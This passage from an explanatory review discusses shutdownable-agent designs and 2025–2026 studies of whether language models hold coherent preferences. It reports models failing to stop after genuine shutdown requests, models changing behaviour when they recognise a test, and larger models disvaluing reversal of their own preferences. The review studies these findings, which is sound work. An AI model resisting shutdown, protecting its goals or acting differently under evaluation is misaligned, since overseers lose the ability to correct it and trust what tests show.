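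For shutdown itself, they give up continuity, not completeness. They rank outcomes first by whether the robot obeyed a shutdown instruction, and use task performance only to break ties. Obeying and achieving nothing therefore ranks above disobeying and producing a million units of task value. This avoids the knife edge, because no improvement in task performance can make up for disobeying. Solving the shutdown problem therefore doesn't strictly require preferential gaps.

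The ranking used by Benavoli and colleagues works if the robot learns that obeying comes first, which they admit is hard to learn from data about preferences. And unless designers limit that priority, the robot would give up any amount of useful work to make disobeying slightly less likely, like Bales's agent that won't accept even a tiny risk of disaster. POST, by contrast, should work even if the robot has learned bad goals, provided it has also learned to have no preference about length.

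### Whether the design could hold for near-term systems

Even if a far more capable agent would complete its preferences, a design that worked for the next few generations of AI systems would give people time to find and correct bad goals. Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument applies less strongly to these systems because they may be unable to change their own preferences. But further training could complete their preferences. If developers used DReST and then rewarded a model only for finishing long tasks, the model might learn to prefer long runs, as the ordinary agents did in the gridworld.

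Current systems sometimes fail to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any single model, at 11.7%. Models often said that the request looked suspicious or that they wanted to finish their work, and some carried on even after confirming that it was genuine.

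The study did not involve DReST training, so it does not test POST, but it does identify a kind of failure that neutrality may not prevent. An agent that has to stop itself can disobey by continuing its task, and it may give up nothing by doing so. POST is better suited to an agent that would have to spend resources to disable a switch that other people control. Near-term systems would therefore also need training to obey requests to stop, or a switch that works without their cooperation.

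Developers could check whether the gap persists by repeating the sweetening test on each new version of a system. They would improve the long run and see whether the system still chose the short one about as often as before. Biyani and colleagues warn that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, and a system that had come to prefer long runs would have a reason to do so.

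## 2025 and 2026: what tests of language models show about their preferences

Cullen and colleagues trained two language models to choose at random between short and long runs. Since 2025, several teams have tested what preferences language models have without such training, which most never get. If models become more coherent as they become more capable, the more capable ones should rank more pairs of options, with fewer contradictions, and act on their rankings.

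### Five hundred events, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) questioned 18 open and 5 proprietary models about 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They described two events at a time, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". This forced choice gave the model no way to express a lack of preference. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

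They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. In their statistical model, each event *x* has an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), as if its value to the language model varied a little from one question to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

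Mazeika and colleagues combined each model's answers to different versions of a question, then measured how decisive the model was on average. They used this as a proxy for completeness, but concede that decisive choices could still be arbitrary. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were more decisive.

The transitivity test looked for circular choices in sampled sets of three events. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three events are circular, so a model that chose between each pair at random would make circular choices a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

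The choices of larger models also fit a single utility function better. These models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when the odds weren't given. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of individual Democratic candidates winning.

These results support the claim that agents become more coherent as they become more capable, but they are weak evidence for Omohundro's explanation. Nobody in the experiments exploited an inconsistent model or gave it a reason to repair its preferences. Larger models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train the models on overlapping text. A larger model may simply learn more accurately how people rank the outcomes in the tests.

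One result points the other way. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. As models grew, a hyperbolic discount curve fitted their answers better and an exponential curve fitted them worse. An agent with a hyperbolic curve changes its mind as time passes. Suppose it divides the value of a sum *n* months away by 1 + 0.2*n*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, which it values at $917. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at $306 and $294. After a year, it will want to reverse that choice. The models answered only from the standpoint of today, so the researchers did not observe any such reversal.

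### Testing the axioms with money

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not reason first. A perfect score on every test is 1.

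| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is always one of the listed labels | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two labels for the same portfolio are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios never conflict | 0.857 to 1.000 |
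| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the odds pass through an even split | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The completeness score measures how much probability a model puts on the answer labels, not whether its preferences are complete in the axiom's sense. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. A model with a preferential gap between two portfolios could get a perfect score by picking a label at random.

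The low reflexivity scores mean that most models strongly favoured one label when both stood for the same portfolio. This doesn't leave the model worse off, because it gets the same portfolio either way.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives was a more serious weakness. For a single comparison, the score is 2/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the factor by which the odds change when the third portfolio is added. A score of 0.920 means the odds change by a factor of 1.17, and a score of 0.122 means they change by a factor of about 15.

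More capable models did not do better on this test. GPT-4o scored 0.301 and GPT-4o mini 0.586, and in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the larger model also scored lower than the smaller one. But a model with strong preferences can score low even when its choices barely change. If its odds of choosing a portfolio fall from 22,000 to 1 to 3,000 to 1, it scores only 0.24, although it still chooses that portfolio more than 99.9% of the time. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not. Changes in strength affect choices only when two options are nearly tied.

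They also fitted the formula

value = *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²),

where *μ* is the return, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures dislike of risk. With one fixed *β* for each model, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' preferences. That leaves little room for gaps, but portfolios are an easy case because two numbers describe each of them completely. A choice between literacy and longer lives would be a harder test.

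The value of *β* varied nearly fourfold between models. Qwen 3 8B's *β* of 0.0031 favours a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation over one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 8B's *β* of 0.0114 favours the second. Knowing only that both models are consistent would not be enough to predict which portfolio either would choose. Buchanan and Foster could also set *β* by giving Llama 3.1 8B further training, so a model's attitude to risk depends on its training as well as its capability.

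In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern on models with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before answering). Thinking models complied with the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B switched sharply from one to the other when their expected payoffs were equal.

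The model was less like an expected utility maximiser when it did not know the odds. It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. A maximiser with no reason to think the unknown chance was above or below 50% would be indifferent. An agent that considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case would be expected to prefer the known odds, as the model did. The model's attitude to risk also depended on the prompt, and it never gambled when the prompt told it to feel mild fear.

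Thinking seems to remove calculation mistakes, as Omohundro and Yudkowsky would expect. But the gambles were over money, so the model did not have to work out for itself how much each outcome was worth.

### What a forced choice can hide

A forced choice is most informative when a model picks the same option every time, in either order and however the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the questions were translated into six other languages, the options were renamed or a long programming task came before the question. A model that is undecided between two options could still answer consistently by following a fixed habit, but the habit would have to produce the same choice despite all these changes.

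An even split is harder to interpret. Models sometimes answered "A" whichever event it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as expressing indifference and average over the two orders, which gives each event a 50% chance. The utilities then fitted the models' other choices much better. But a model with a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album might also answer "A" both times. Telling the gap from indifference would require sweetening one of them.

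Neither Mazeika and colleagues' completeness score nor Buchanan and Foster's includes a sweetening test. The continuity test on portfolios comes closest, since it improves one portfolio step by step and compares each version with a fixed alternative. If a model had a gap in its preferences, its choices might stay near an even split for several steps. But the score records only whether the odds cross an even split, which they would do with or without a gap.

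A utility function can also fit a model's choices well even when the model has a preferential gap. Suppose the egg and the album have the same average utility, and adding a dollar to the egg raises its average by 3.3. If the egg's utility has a spread of 1 with or without the dollar, the formula gives the egg with the dollar a 99% chance of beating the egg alone. If the album's utility has a spread of 50, the egg with the dollar has only a 53% chance of beating the album. The album's large spread reproduces the gap by representing its value as very noisy.

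The formula could not do the same if researchers sweetened both objects. A model with a gap in its preferences would also take the album with a dollar over the album alone 99% of the time, so the album's spread would have to be small too. The formula would then wrongly predict that adding a dollar to either object would decide the choice between the egg and the album. Researchers could therefore detect the gap with questions much like the ones they already ask.

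Mazeika and colleagues' most striking result is open to a similar doubt. They asked GPT-4o about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, fitted a curve to the answers for each country, and calculated from the curves that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This method produces an exchange rate for any two countries with well-fitting curves, even if the model has no settled rate.

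### Rankings that do not affect effort

Even a complete ranking would not show that a model tries to bring about what it ranks highly. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these were still answers to questions about preferences, so they don't show whether the models would act on them.

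Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They gave seven models forced choices about saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals and adopting political policies. Utilities fitted to the other choices predicted 94.4% of those held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

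The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome had been promised for each. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 comparisons and used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

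| What the prompt contained | Compared with | How often its text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| A plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

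A high-ranked outcome had no clear effect on the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but a plea for effort clearly improved it in 25 of them. So the models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did. A model that aimed only to bring about highly ranked outcomes would already have done its best to win funding for them, so a plea would not have improved its writing.

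The experiment does not prove that the models have no preferences. A model may rank nationalities when someone asks and still do equally careful work for every cause, as a doctor does for patients she likes and dislikes. The model may also treat the sponsor as fictional. Slama and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Ackerman discuss, found that models' preferences predicted some refusals and some of their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

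On this evidence, a model's preferences can be very consistent without directing its work. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. The researchers note that this does not mean current models actively resist changes to their values, so the result does not confirm that capable agents protect their goals.

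### Asking for amounts

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for dollar amounts to test whether the models' judgments were consistent about how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. The models judged the preferences of a user described in the prompt, so the results concern their estimates of someone else's values rather than their own.

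The researchers asked models the most a user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for flight X and up to $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $380, the user gains $100 from X and $70 from Y, so Y would have to be $30 cheaper to match X. If the model answers $60 when asked directly for that price difference, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

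Ford and colleagues asked each model the same 300 questions 15 times. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they could rule out a single utility function in all nine groups of questions, and for Qwen 3.6 27B they could do so in four. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question were detectably different in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5%. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels.

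Qwen had the fewest detectable disagreements but the largest average error for hotels, probably because its answers varied more, which made disagreements harder to detect. So the number of disagreements is a poor guide to which model is most coherent. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy, and people give inconsistent answers to such questions too. Still, in recent, capable models, the test found large inconsistencies of a kind that forced choices would mostly miss.

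### Consistent errors and random errors

If capable systems pursue stable goals, their failures should be consistent, because a system with the wrong goal will keep steering towards it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average:

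error = bias² + variance.

They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so a model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of 0.

The Brier score, one of the error measures the researchers used, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right. If a model answers A on 60% of attempts and B on the rest, the sums are as follows.

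- Each wrong attempt has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
- The average answer gives A 60% and B 40%, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.
- The variance is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48.
- The incoherence is 0.48/0.8 = 60%.

If the model improves and answers A 90% of the time, the error falls to 0.2, bias² to 0.02 and the variance to 0.18. Incoherence rises to 90%, even though the model is more reliable and its answers vary less. In a case like this, incoherence always equals the share of right answers, as long as the model is sometimes wrong. So a rise in incoherence can simply mean that a model has stopped making the same mistake every time.

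Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. A model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, so the fact that harder questions take longer might explain part of the trend but not all of it. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain why the longer ones were more incoherent.

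Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Some of this rise may come from the arithmetic above, if the smaller models repeated one wrong answer and the larger ones sometimes found the right one.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

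Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. With four attempts, the variance of 0.48 in the first example would fall to 0.12 and the incoherence to 27%. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Allowing models more reasoning also reduced incoherence slightly in most cases, which fits Tak and colleagues' finding that thinking helps, even though the attempts that happen to run long are less consistent.

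Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and that scale alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence. This is evidence against convergent rationality, at least against the idea that models automatically become more rational as they get larger. But they tested models from 2025, and METR has since measured much longer time horizons.

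Their measure also differs from coherence in decision theory. Thornley and colleagues trained an agent to choose at random between short and long runs. If a researcher counted only long runs as correct, this agent would have high variance even though it was doing what its training rewarded. A model that made the same circular series of trades every time would be incoherent in the decision-theory sense but have no variance.

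Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can calculate bias only when they know the right answer, so their method does not easily apply to open-ended goals. They also distinguish a model's failure to meet its training objective from a mistake in the objective itself, and believe their tasks involved little of the latter. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify the objective badly, greater capability would remove the other errors and leave a model that consistently pursues the wrong objective.
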